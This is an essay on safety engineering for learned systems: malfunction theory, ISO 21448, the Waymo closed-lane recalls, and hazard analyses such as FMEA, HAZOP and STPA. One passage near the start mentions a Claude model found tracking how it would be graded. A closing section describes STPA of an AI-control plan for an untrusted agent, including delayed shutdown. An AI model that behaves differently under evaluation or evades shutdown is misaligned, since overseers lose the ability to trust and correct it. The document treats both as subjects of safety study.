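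Whether such a share is enough depends on the use. A diagram of a single reply may be enough to learn why the clinic's assistant once gave a wrong dose. Internal evidence can also reveal what doesn't appear in the output, as when Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was tracking how it would be graded. But under DO-178C, the argument that no unintended function is present depends on accounting for *all* the code. Finding an unexplained branch is useful because the rest has been explained. When half the computation is unexplained, one more unexplained feature doesn't stand out. The philosopher's question about functions is therefore closely connected to the engineer's question about coverage. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety requires understanding a network's functional organisation, and recommends using the discovery strategies of the life sciences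 to get that understanding. Biologists have learned a great deal with those strategies, but they don't certify organisms as free of unintended functions.

A description of what a network's parts do is also specific to one set of weights. The ten units of a small layer can be put in any of about 3.6 million orders without changing what the network computes, provided their weights move with them, so a unit's position doesn't identify its function after retraining. Researchers might still find many of the same features in the retrained network.

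### Networks trained to be readable

Some researchers train networks that should be easier to read, instead of trying to decipher ordinary ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all the weights forced to stay at zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For a set of simple tasks on computer code, they then searched for the smallest part of the network that could do the job with everything else disabled.

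One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this had a handful of units. Some detected that a quotation had begun and which mark it used, and a later component copied this information to where the closing mark belonged. An engineer could draw this circuit, trace the requirement to each part, and predict what would happen if a part failed. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability.

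Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with the same capabilities, and their models were tiny compared with commercial systems. In effect, they gave up most of what made training attractive to get back something like a design.

That exchange might be worth making for a small network with a narrow task. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, are so small that a good deal of extra training would be practical. The pedestrian detector is a harder case, because nobody has shown that a readable network can match the accuracy of an unreadable one on street scenes. A detector that engineers understand but that misses more people would be a poor choice.

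## Whether a wrong output is a malfunction

Suppose a car hits a woman crossing a road at dusk. Its pedestrian detector gave a probability of 0.2 that she was a pedestrian, and the car brakes only above 0.5. Investigators find that the camera was clean, the memory chip held every weight correctly and the processor made no arithmetic errors. When they rerun the network on the same image, it outputs 0.2 again, as it would have in any other car of that model.

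ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, roughly a failure or unintended behaviour judged against the design intent. Nobody intended the detector to miss her, so on a generous reading it malfunctioned. But the standard's methods are designed to find faults, abnormal conditions that can make a part fail, and the investigators haven't found one. If the detector always misses a certain share of people at dusk, those misses are part of its normal performance. Engineers rarely have to choose between these readings for the pressure trip, because when the valve fails to close they can usually find something that stuck, broke or had the wrong setting.

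### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguish two easily confused kinds of malfunction in *On malfunctioning software*. One is *dysfunction*, in which an artifact is less reliable or less effective at its function than people can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is less reliable, because it usually starts the car but fails when the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windscreen wiper is less effective, because it works every time, but badly.

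Judging whether something is malfunctioning always means comparing it with other things of the same type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not malfunctioning if other cheap dart guns miss as often. A single failure also proves little, because malfunction depends on what the thing is capable of, and an anti-aircraft missile in perfect condition can still miss its target.

An artifact *misfunctions* if it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful effect. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a film camera that took good pictures but could overheat and burn the person holding it. Exhaust fumes from a petrol car don't count as long as drivers have no comparable alternative, but they could count as cleaner cars become as cheap and convenient.

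Floridi and colleagues treat prohibitions, such as not burning anyone, as constraints on how an artifact performs its function. Someone might object that a camera's function is to take pictures *without burning anyone*, so the overheating camera dysfunctions. Floridi and colleagues reply that a function that included every such prohibition would have to end in "and so on", the same difficulty Vaesen found with the electric shaver.

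An error by the detector can be a dysfunction or a misfunction, depending on whether one is assessing the detector or the whole car. If the car brakes hard for the shadow of a fence, the detector has failed at its own task. But the car has still done its job of carrying people, though with a dangerous side effect, so for the car the braking looks more like a misfunction.

Floridi and colleagues also separate types from tokens. A type is roughly a design, such as a camera model, and a token is one instance of it, such as the camera in someone's hand. If every camera of one model failed to take pictures, they would call the model badly designed. They wouldn't say that each camera dysfunctions, because each does as well as anyone can expect of that model. In practice, an owner can have one bad camera repaired, but the manufacturer has to recall a bad model.

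### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi and colleagues use these definitions to argue that a copy of a program can't malfunction. Suppose a programmer means to multiply *x* by *y* but types a plus sign. The error is the programmer's, and every copy of the program then adds correctly, so no copy is less reliable than the others. If one copy does behave differently, the cause is the hardware it runs on.

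Their main example is a bug in the online game EVE Online. *About the boot.ini issue* (Thorsteinsson, 2007), written by the head of the game's software group, reports that an upgrade released that December deleted a file that Windows needs to start up and that shared its name with one of the game's files. Several thousand computers failed to start, but every copy of the upgrade had the flaw, so there was no normal copy for the others to fall short of.

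Floridi and colleagues allow that a software *type* can misfunction in a loose sense, if it has a side effect that a comparable program could avoid while doing the same job. They still attribute the misfunction to an error in the design or specification.

The first half of this argument applies well to the detector. A manufacturer copies the same weights into every car, so the detector that missed the woman is no worse than the rest. The second half is harder to apply. In the multiplication program, a reviewer can point to the plus sign and find out who typed it, but no single weight in the detector is wrong, and nobody typed the weights. Floridi and colleagues also judge a copy by what its program computes, which in the example is a sum. By that rule a network is never wrong, because it always computes what its weights make it compute. An investigator needs a standard from outside the network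 to say that it should have found the woman. For the multiplication program that standard is the specification, but the detector has only a partial specification.

An investigator could look for the design error in the choices people did make. Perhaps the engineers collected too few images taken at dusk, set the braking threshold too high, or approved the car for driving at night when they shouldn't have. But the same choices can produce quite different networks, as they did in McCoy and colleagues' 100 training runs. Two runs with the same design could produce one detector that finds the woman and another that misses her. In that case, the investigator could fault the engineers only for using a procedure that left too much to chance, or for having no test that would have told the two networks apart.

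The definitions also allow us to treat the training procedure as the type and each network it produces as a token. A network can then dysfunction by turning out worse than others from the same procedure. Floridi and colleagues accept that whether an artifact malfunctions depends on the level at which one describes it, so they couldn't easily rule this out. But dysfunction also requires a justified expectation, and when networks from the same procedure differ as much as McCoy's did, it is hard to say what anyone was justified in expecting.

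De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument even for ordinary software. They say it presupposes that software is a self-contained unit ("self-containedness") and that the engineer completely controls what a machine does through it ("complete control"). They think neither is true of current practice. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and organisations take part in creating and running it. A program can therefore perform badly without a hardware failure or a design error. They also point out that the argument gives software engineers more extensive responsibilities than the makers of other artifacts have. In a short post about the paper, with the same title, De Haas (2025) adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it.

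Engineers are even further from complete control over a network than programmers are over ordinary software. Programmers miss faults because there is too much code to check, but they can recognise a wrong plus sign when they see one. An engineer could look at every weight in the detector and still not recognise a faulty one. Engineers keep some control, since they can add images taken at dusk and retrain. The new network may well find the woman, but they can't work out in advance what else will change. So a wrong output from sound hardware isn't automatically a design error. To call it one, someone has to show what a competent team would have collected, tested or ruled out.

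Self-containedness is a more mixed case. In a narrow sense, the detector is more self-contained than the EVE Online upgrade was, since it deletes no files and its output depends only on the weights and the image. But the image comes through a lens, a sensor and processing software, perhaps all from other companies. If a supplier changes how the camera sharpens images, the detector may start to miss people even though no part has broken and no weight has changed.

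The reply from the clinic's language model depends partly on things outside the model: instructions that another company's software adds to the nurse's question, any documents the software retrieves, and usually a random choice among likely next words. A wrong dose could come from any of these or from a combination of them.

Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, share the worry about overburdening software engineers but doubt that de Haas and Houkes have removed the burden. They say that in the EVE Online case, de Haas and Houkes end up blaming the engineers of Windows for letting a game delete the startup file, which only moves the blame from some software engineers to others. This criticism seems fair for EVE Online but applies less well to the clinic, where some of the people who shaped the wrong answer aren't engineers.

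### Errors of design, prediction and justification

Buda and colleagues classify the errors of learned systems without first deciding whether software can malfunction. Like Ratti, they divide a system into the training sample, the training engine and the learned model. They argue that the learned model has no functional specification of its own, because its function results from running the engine on the sample. An assessor should therefore judge the three components together.

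*Errors of design* are inconsistent or incomplete choices in the sample or the engine. Pairing a loss function with the wrong kind of output is inconsistent. A common loss for yes-or-no labels is −ln *p* if the right answer is yes and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is no, where *p* is the network's output. This works only if *p* lies between 0 and 1. If the last layer only replaces negative sums with zero, it can output 1.7, and the logarithm of −0.7 isn't a real number. A design is incomplete if, for example, it leaves out the batch size and the software uses an unsuitable default. A reviewer can find these errors, and whoever made the choice is responsible for them in the usual way.

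*Errors of prediction* are outputs that don't match the truth, like the 0.2 for the woman at dusk. Buda and colleagues write the true answer as *Y* = *F*(*X*) + ε, where *F* is the function that the network is supposed to learn and ε is the effect of everything the input doesn't show. The network learns only an approximation, F̂. Its error therefore has two parts:

*Y* − F̂(*X*) = [ *F*(*X*) − F̂(*X*) ] + ε

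Better data or a better network can shrink the part in brackets, but no change to the network can remove ε. For example, if a van completely hides a child, the image contains no trace of the child for a detector to find.

Buda and colleagues conclude that prediction errors are inevitable. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, by which all classifiers do equally well on new inputs when averaged over all possible sets of data. The theorem is weaker support than they suggest, and weaker than the hidden child argument. Its average includes imaginary worlds where how something looks has no bearing on whether it is a person, so it implies little about how good a detector can be on real roads.

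If errors are inevitable, calling each one a malfunction would make every network permanently defective. Buda and colleagues describe an alternative in which a system miscomputes only if the distribution of its outputs is too far from a reference distribution. On this view, a network miscomputes when it misses more than an agreed share of people at dusk, not when it misses one woman.

Someone then has to choose the reference for judging an output, and that choice can change whether the output counts as a malfunction. Buda and colleagues imagine a system that classifies faces as male or female and is given a photo of a man whose features are associated with women in its training images. Labeling him female would be factually wrong, but labeling him male would depart from the pattern in the training sample.

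*Errors of justification* are correct outputs produced for the wrong reasons. In a well-known case, a classifier that told wolves from dogs relied on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training images often stood in snow. The detector would make the same kind of error if it detected people on zebra crossings mainly from the stripes. This category is especially useful for safety because an engineer can call the detector defective before it has missed anyone. But the engineer has to look for the defect, either by inspecting the network or by testing it on people away from crossings.

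For unforeseen uses, Buda and colleagues propose that a system miscomputes only if it allows a use that its specification explicitly forbids. They mention Tatsuo Horiuchi, a retired man who made digital art with Excel's drawing tools, a use nobody had planned or ruled out. The definition suits language models because nobody planned most of their uses. But it also implies that the first infections by the ILOVEYOU virus of 2000, which stole passwords and spread by email, weren't miscomputations, because the developers of the software it exploited had not explicitly excluded such a use beforehand. Safety assessors need to count harms like these even if nobody has forbidden them yet.

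### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

The automotive standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers accidents like the one at dusk. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system's own limits rather than its faults. It complements ISO 26262 and applies mainly to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to detect and interpret what is around the car, such as emergency braking and automated driving.

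The standard's central term is *functional insufficiency*, a shortcoming in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. If the engineers' definition of a pedestrian leaves out people in wheelchairs, the specification is insufficient. If the definition includes them but the detector often misses them in poor light, the detector's performance is insufficient.

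An insufficiency does no harm until the car meets a *triggering condition*, a feature of the situation that sets off the wrong reaction. In the accident at dusk, the insufficiency might be weak detection of dark clothing against a dark background, and the trigger might be a woman in a dark coat on an unlit stretch of road. The car doesn't brake, which is the hazardous behaviour, and harm follows if she is in its path and can't get out of the way. Engineers look for such combinations during development, much as a hazard study team looks for causes of overpressure, but they have to look for triggers in the world as well as weaknesses in the system.

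ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a car might meet into four areas:

| | Known scenarios | Unknown scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: engineers confirm that the car copes | Area 4: the car would cope, but nobody has checked |
| Hazardous | Area 2: engineers change the function or restrict its use | Area 3: engineers search for these and estimate the remaining risk |

A scenario in which the car fails to detect a person in a dark coat might start out in area 3, which covers hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet. Once a test drive reveals the problem, the scenario moves to area 2, for known hazardous scenarios. Engineers could move it to area 1, for known scenarios that are not hazardous, by improving the detector enough, adding another sensor, lowering the car's speed at night, or disabling the function on unlit roads. The manufacturer aims to make areas 2 and 3 small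 enough to meet the criteria it set beforehand for acceptable risk, and keeps watching for new scenarios after the car goes on sale.

Under this approach, harm doesn't have to start with a fault, so the investigators of the accident at dusk no longer need to find something broken or settle whether software can malfunction. Engineers have no failed part to replace, so they make repairs by altering the function, its data or its operating conditions. The manufacturer can release a detector that it knows will sometimes miss people, provided the remaining risk is acceptable.

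ISO 21448 departs from older practice less than its new vocabulary suggests. Under IEC 61508, harm that results from a flaw in the specification is a systematic failure, and a definition of pedestrians that omits wheelchair users is surely such a flaw. The standards differ more in how engineers respond, since IEC 61508 has them try to prevent systematic failures through a disciplined process, whereas ISO 21448 has them assume that some insufficiencies will survive any process and look for the conditions that expose them.

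ISO 21448 keeps the idea of an intended function. Engineers can call a scenario hazardous only if they know what the car was supposed to do in it. "Brake for people in the car's path" is precise enough for that, even without a rule that gives the right output for every image. A general-purpose language model has no such function until somebody puts it to use. If the clinic decides that its assistant should answer staff questions about adult doses from a published list, it can then look for insufficiencies and triggers, such as a drug with two similar names. The model's developer can't do this for the clinic without knowing how the clinic uses the model.

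### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Several incidents in autumn 2026 show how the two vocabularies apply to a real case. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets and filed a recall. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, and the recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

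No report establishes why the cars entered the closed lanes. Waymo has cited only "unusual circumstances" in which a vehicle may enter a closed lane and keep driving, and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company said there were no collisions or injuries.

More is public about similar incidents that spring. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describes six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and seven cars that drove between cones into a construction area near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo attributed the problem to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". It updated the software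 to recognise such zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The autumn incidents may or may not have had the same cause.

An investigator looking for a malfunction would first ask what had broken. None of the reports mentions a failed sensor or computer. A worn part in a single car is also an unlikely explanation, because three cars entered the same closure on one day and the recall covered the whole fleet, though a shared hardware flaw remains possible. In the terms of Floridi and colleagues, the problem seems to lie in the type and not in a token. The NHTSA filing fits that pattern for the spring, since Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the 3,871 systems it covered had the defect. Evidently, a car can be defective in the legal sense even when every other car in the fleet has the same fault.

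The investigator would then look for a design error but be unable to establish whether there was one. Even the fuller explanation from the spring doesn't settle whether the system failed to recognise a construction zone, which would be an error of prediction, or had a wrong priority. A wrong priority would be a design error if an engineer had written it down, but much harder to classify if training had produced it. The filing doesn't disclose which parts of the system are learned.

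ISO 21448's terms fit the autumn incidents better. The intended function includes staying out of closed lanes, and the hazardous behaviour is entering one and driving on. But Waymo hasn't published what was unusual about the circumstances, so outsiders can't identify the insufficiency or the triggering condition, or say with any confidence which of the standard's four areas the incidents belong in. The spring incidents had made construction closures a known hazard, and the June update should have moved them from area 2 to area 1. The update may not have fixed the problem for closures like the autumn ones, or the autumn closures may have had some further feature that nobody had met before, which would put them in area 3.

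Waymo's other recall that day provides an example of a trigger. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished a software update for the problem by 6 November.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo and the regulator also disagree about how to describe the freeway incidents. The company called them "largely isolated incidents" and pointed to its record of far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. The regulator saw a pattern of recurring incursions that earlier corrections hadn't stopped. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an insufficiency with a rare trigger causes few incidents per million miles, but those incidents recur whenever the trigger does.

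Keeping the cars off freeways works whatever the cause, since it removes the conditions in which the behaviour can occur. According to Potter, the department won't lift the restriction until Waymo proves that its cars reliably detect roadworks, emergency vehicles and similar hazards on freeways and respond properly. Waymo could not meet that demand just by finding and replacing a faulty part.

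## Hazard analysis when failure modes cannot be listed from parts

Hazard analysis is a structured way of working out how a system could do harm and what could cause that harm. Engineers use it to find out before a car goes on sale that it might, for example, drive into closed lanes or miss a woman in a dark coat. Most of the methods are 50 to 70 years old, according to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), and they suit systems like the pressure trip, whose parts an analyst can list. Analysts can also apply them to a car with a learned detector, but they soon reach a step that requires information about parts, which is not available for the network.

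### Listing the ways a part can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes back to military technology of the 1940s. Analysts list the parts of a system and their functions, then write down the ways each part can fail and how each failure would affect the rest of the system. They usually also grade each failure by how severe, how likely and how noticeable it would be. The results go in a table, and engineers deal with the worst failures first. The method assumes that accidents begin when a part fails, that each part has a short list of failure modes, and that analysts can study the parts one at a time.

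A few rows for a pressure transmitter and for the pedestrian detector might look like this:

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | Stuck high | Wiring fault | One more high reading would shut a healthy well |
| Transmitter | Stuck low | Blocked sensing line | Both other transmitters must now work |
| Transmitter | Frozen at its last value | Electronics hang | As for stuck low, but the reading looks normal until the pressure changes |
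| Detector | Misses a person | ? | The car doesn't brake |
| Detector | Reports a person who isn't there | ? | The car brakes for nothing |
| Detector | Puts the box in the wrong place | ? | The car misjudges who is in its path |

The transmitter's failure modes also describe outputs, since "stuck low" is what an operator would see on a screen. But in each case an engineer can say what has happened inside the transmitter, and can inspect the sensing line or replace the electronics. The list is also nearly complete, because a transmitter reports a single number, which can be wrong in only a limited number of ways. "Misses a person", by contrast, is a single row that covers every person in every scene the car will encounter.

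Analysts can replace some of the question marks by listing causes as they would for a transmitter. For example, mud on the lens or a corrupted memory chip can make the detector miss someone. In the accident at dusk, however, the lens was clean and the chip was sound, so an analyst could only write that the weights give a low probability for that image, which restates the failure mode. Analysts would also produce identical tables for two detectors trained from different random seeds, even if one tended to miss wheelchair users and the other tended to miss people carrying umbrellas.

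Engineers have adapted the method by taking the list of wrong outputs as given and working forwards from it. The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends asking of every learned model how its predictions may be wrong and what hazards could follow. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) mentions tools inspired by FMEA for anticipating how AI models may behave in adversarial, unexpected or extreme conditions. This analysis is useful because the designers of the brakes and the speed controller can learn which errors they have to handle, though it doesn't show the detector's designers what to repair. Rismani and colleagues also object that such tools treat the model in isolation, so an analyst can overlook harm that depends on how people or other software respond to its output.

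### Working back from the accident

Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. Analysts choose an accident they want to prevent, ask what could directly cause it, and repeat the question for each cause until they reach events they can treat as basic, such as a valve sticking. They join the causes with OR where any one is enough and with AND where several must occur together. To draw the tree, they need a fairly detailed plan of the system. The tree gives them every minimal combination of basic events that leads to the accident. They assume that each event either happens or doesn't, and that the combination determines whether the accident follows.

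For the trip, the event to prevent is that the gate valve stays open at dangerously high pressure. Let V mean that the gate valve sticks, L that the logic solver never orders a trip, S₁ and S₂ that a solenoid valve fails to act, and T₁, T₂ and T₃ that a transmitter reads low. Either solenoid can close the valve alone, and two high readings are enough for a trip, so

valve stays open = V or L or (S₁ and S₂) or (T₁ and T₂) or (T₁ and T₃) or (T₂ and T₃)

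An engineer can see from the fault tree that the gate valve and the logic solver have no backup. The engineer still has to remember to add a shared calibration mistake, which would make all three transmitters read low. But every branch of the tree ends at something an engineer can inspect, test or duplicate.

For the car, the event might be that it fails to brake for a person in its path. Below that, the analyst lists the possible causes: the brakes fail, the speed controller has a bug, or the detector misses the person. The first two branches continue down to worn parts and lines of code. Under "detector misses", the analyst can add branches for the lens and the memory chip, but if the detector misses the person despite a clear image and working hardware, the analyst cannot break that failure down further. *Safety* therefore counts a wrong prediction as a root cause.

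A program's variables have meanings, so a tree for the logic solver could include "the stored pressure limit is wrong". The units of a network don't have clear meanings as variables, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. To continue the branch inside the network, an analyst would first have to discover what groups of units do.

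The analyst can instead list conditions in the street, such as dusk, a dark coat or a wheelbarrow. ISO 21448 calls these triggering conditions, and they are useful for planning tests. But unlike the events in a fault tree, they only make a failure more likely. If two transmitters read low, the trip fails every time, whereas a detector may miss one woman in a dark coat at dusk and find another a minute later. The analyst also can't show that the list is complete.

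### Departures from what the designers intended

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the engineers used for the compression plant, does not need to start from a failed part. For each section of the plant, the team combines guide words such as *no*, *more*, *less*, *reverse* and *late* with quantities such as flow and pressure. For each combination that makes sense, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and records recommended actions. In the line to the injection wells, the consequence of "more pressure" is burst tubing, and the safeguard is the trip. For "reverse flow", the team would ask whether gas could come back up from a well. The team assumes that it knows the intended state of every section, that this state is safe, and that trouble appears as a departure from it.

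A team could treat the detector's output as one of the sections. The intention might be to draw one box around each person in time for the car to stop. *No* then gives a missed person, *more* gives a phantom, *late* gives a box that arrives after the car should have braked, and *part of* gives a box around only someone's legs because a parked van hides the rest. So far this resembles the FMEA table. The team can go beyond it by applying the words to the scene, which gives *less* light, *more* people, or someone *other than* upright. That might well have identified the case of the woman at dusk without any knowledge of the weights.

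In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered using HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees to analyse a language-model agent that writes code inside an AI company, but decided against them. They objected that HAZOP needs well-defined sections with a clear design intent, that FMEA is less suited to dangers arising from how components interact, and that fault trees assume an identifiable triggering event, which may not exist if people lose control of a system gradually.

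HAZOP teams can also miss things in an ordinary chemical plant. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues at a fertiliser plant, where facilitators with decades of experience led a HAZOP that produced 436 actions. It didn't identify the need to cut off a seal gas supply when a reactor called the methanator tripped, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, unaware of the fire, later analysed the same design using the newer method that Leveson helped develop. Both teams found physical causes such as a blocked valve, and the researchers found that the main difference lay in matters the HAZOP hadn't adequately considered.

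### Accidents in which nothing fails

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the older methods have gaps because they depend on an incomplete idea of why accidents happen. Analysts who believe that accidents come from failed components look for failures, but components can also cause an accident by working as designed in a combination nobody thought through.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, is a warning against relying on a pressure trip. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short maintenance stop and warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene didn't react with the catalyst pellets in the reactor. Tests had shown this years earlier, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets, and gas built up. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation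 vessel rose above its maximum level, so an automatic protection system closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

The protection system and the relief devices all worked as their designers intended. An FMEA of the protection system would have covered a failure to close the route, and perhaps closing it for no reason, but at Moerdijk the system closed the route for its intended purpose.

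According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), analysts who study parts separately and then add up the results assume that the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that can be examined two at a time. Leveson and Thomas think these assumptions are close enough to the truth for the electromechanical systems of the past, but not for systems full of software.

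Leveson proposed replacing the chain of failures with an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which safety is a matter of control. A *controller*, which can be a person or a thing, gives commands to a *controlled process* and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a *process model*, its current picture of the process's state. People have to set up these loops to keep the system within certain constraints, such as a maximum reactor pressure. Managers and regulators are controllers too. An accident happens when the loops don't enforce the constraints, and a failed part is only one possible reason.

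The Mars Polar Lander shows how a wrong process model can cause a crash. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. In the terms of a tutorial by Thomas (2024), the controller gave the command to disable the thrusters while the spacecraft was in the air because its process model wrongly indicated that it had landed.

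Under IEC 61508, the lander's missing requirement would count as a systematic failure. But classifying such flaws doesn't help an analyst find them, and a table of failed parts has no row for them.

A trained network only partly fits Leveson's account of software. Leveson writes that software causes losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe. In the accident at dusk, no part broke and the developers did not intend the behaviour. An analyst can still describe the accident as a fault in the control loop, because the braking software received wrong feedback and its process model represented the road as empty.

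### Four questions about every command

Leveson and Thomas built system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on this model. Analysts first ask stakeholders which losses they can't accept and which states of the whole system could lead to those losses. They then draw the control loops. For each control action, meaning a command a controller can give, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. Finally, they look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe command or stop a safe one from taking effect. The output is a set of constraints and requirements, each traceable to a loss.

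In a teaching exercise on a chemical reactor, Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, lists only two losses: people die from exposure to a toxic chemical, and the company loses money. The trip could use almost the same pair, with sour gas as the chemical. The four questions then give the following for the trip and the car:

| How the command becomes unsafe | "Close the gate valve" | "Brake" |
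|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The pressure passes the limit and the valve stays open | The car keeps going towards a person |
| The controller gives it and this does harm | The valve closes and the gas upstream has nowhere to go | The car stops for a shadow with a lorry close behind |
| It comes at the wrong time | The valve closes after the tubing has burst | The car brakes too late to stop |
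| It lasts too long or not long enough | The valve reopens while the pressure is still high | The car moves off with the person still in front |

The Moerdijk accident would belong in the second row. For that row, the analyst has to consider what happens when the valve closes correctly, a case that no list of valve failures includes.

On the car's side, the analyst needs to know very little about the network. In one scenario for the first row, the detector gives a person a low probability, so the braking software acts as if the road were clear. The analyst can't explain the low probability any better than with the fault tree, but can still do the next task, which is to find a constraint that holds whatever the reason. The car might have to drive slowly enough at night to stop for someone it detects late, or might not be allowed to treat a low probability as proof of an empty road. In the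 trip, too, engineers would protect the well against a transmitter that reads low before they knew why it did.

STPA replaces knowledge of parts with three other kinds of knowledge, which the analyst has to supply. The first is a list of the losses to prevent, which is easy to agree on for a reactor that could explode but harder for a chat assistant. The second is a list of the commands each controller can give. The car has a few, such as brake, accelerate and steer. The third is a model of the controlled process, since nobody can say when braking is too late without knowing how quickly the car slows down. When a nurse acts on a language model's answer, the controlled process includes the nurse, whose behaviour is harder to predict than a car's stopping distance.

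Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison STPA had found all the causes the older methods found, and many more. In 2026 Leveson wrote more cautiously that there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, and that many published ones used inexperienced STPA teams on very simple systems. Those weaknesses would tend to make STPA look worse than it is, but they also leave the 2018 claim, which comes from the method's developers, with little support.

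### STPA on systems that learn

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three systems: a Dutch program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian insulin controller that uses reinforcement learning, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. In the sepsis case, they identified a hazard that doctors could misdiagnose a baby because of how they interpret an imperfect alert. Auditing the model alone could show acceptable accuracy without revealing this hazard. The sepsis model is a linear regression, far simpler than a neural network, so the danger comes from the system around the model rather than from anything opaque inside it.

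They also found that the model's place in the control loop can change while its weights stay the same. The alert is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, it becomes in effect a controller, and the analyst has to ask the four questions about it. The dosing assistant would become a controller in the same way if the clinic told its nurses to follow the assistant's answers. Other scenarios involved retraining, updates and new uses that the safeguards don't keep up with. According to Rismani and colleagues, analysts who use STPA on systems with fixed capabilities don't usually consider these.

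To check whether the list of hazards was complete, the lead author compared it with the literature and consulted experts. Rismani and colleagues say their loss scenarios aren't exhaustive, and suggest having several analysts do the work and compare lists. Comparing the lists would show how much the result depends on the analyst, though analysts with the same training could all overlook the same thing.

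A learned controller creates a difficulty that the sepsis alert doesn't. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, analysed a simulated delivery drone whose network turns sensor readings directly into flight actions. Nobody had specified separate commands to which the four questions could be applied, so the researchers divided the flight into three tasks (take-off and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and landing) and treated "obstacle avoidance" as if it were a command. Since they couldn't find the causes of unsafe behaviour by reading a control algorithm, they disturbed the simulation and watched what happened.

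In still air the drone got past a single tree on every flight. Its success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind (metres per second) | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Every flight without wind succeeded, yet the drone came closer to the tree than the permitted 25 centimetres. The team noticed this because they had written down the minimum distance as a constraint beforehand. They would have missed it if they had counted only successful flights. With three trees instead of one, the success rate fell to 90 percent even without wind.

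Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. That seems generous, because the drone failed one flight in twenty at that speed and broke the distance rule in calm air. They do not claim completeness, since such tests can miss rare cases and a simulator may differ from a real forest. Their method keeps the losses and constraints of STPA but searches for causes by testing.

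### Language models inside an organisation

Hazard analyses of general-purpose models have mostly studied the companies that use them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined a plan by Korbak and colleagues for an AI company that lets a language-model agent of unknown trustworthiness help with its research. The loss to avoid was the theft of intellectual property. One of the commands analyzed was the responsible team's order to shut the agent down, which could be unsafe if, for example, it came too late.

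Mylius then asked why a team might delay after noticing something was wrong. The company might be under pressure to finish urgent work, the team might believe extra monitoring was enough, or the security staff might lack the authority to overrule the heads of research. No test of the model would reveal any of these causes. Korbak and colleagues' outline of a safety case didn't make them explicit, but it wasn't meant to be exhaustive. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them, and compared the STPA results with that outline, not with what a HAZOP team would have produced from the same material.

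Mylius also answers the complaint that the method takes too much work. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to analyze the company's own services, and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging evidence about the effort required, but the trial covered conventional software, whose engineers could look up what each component does.

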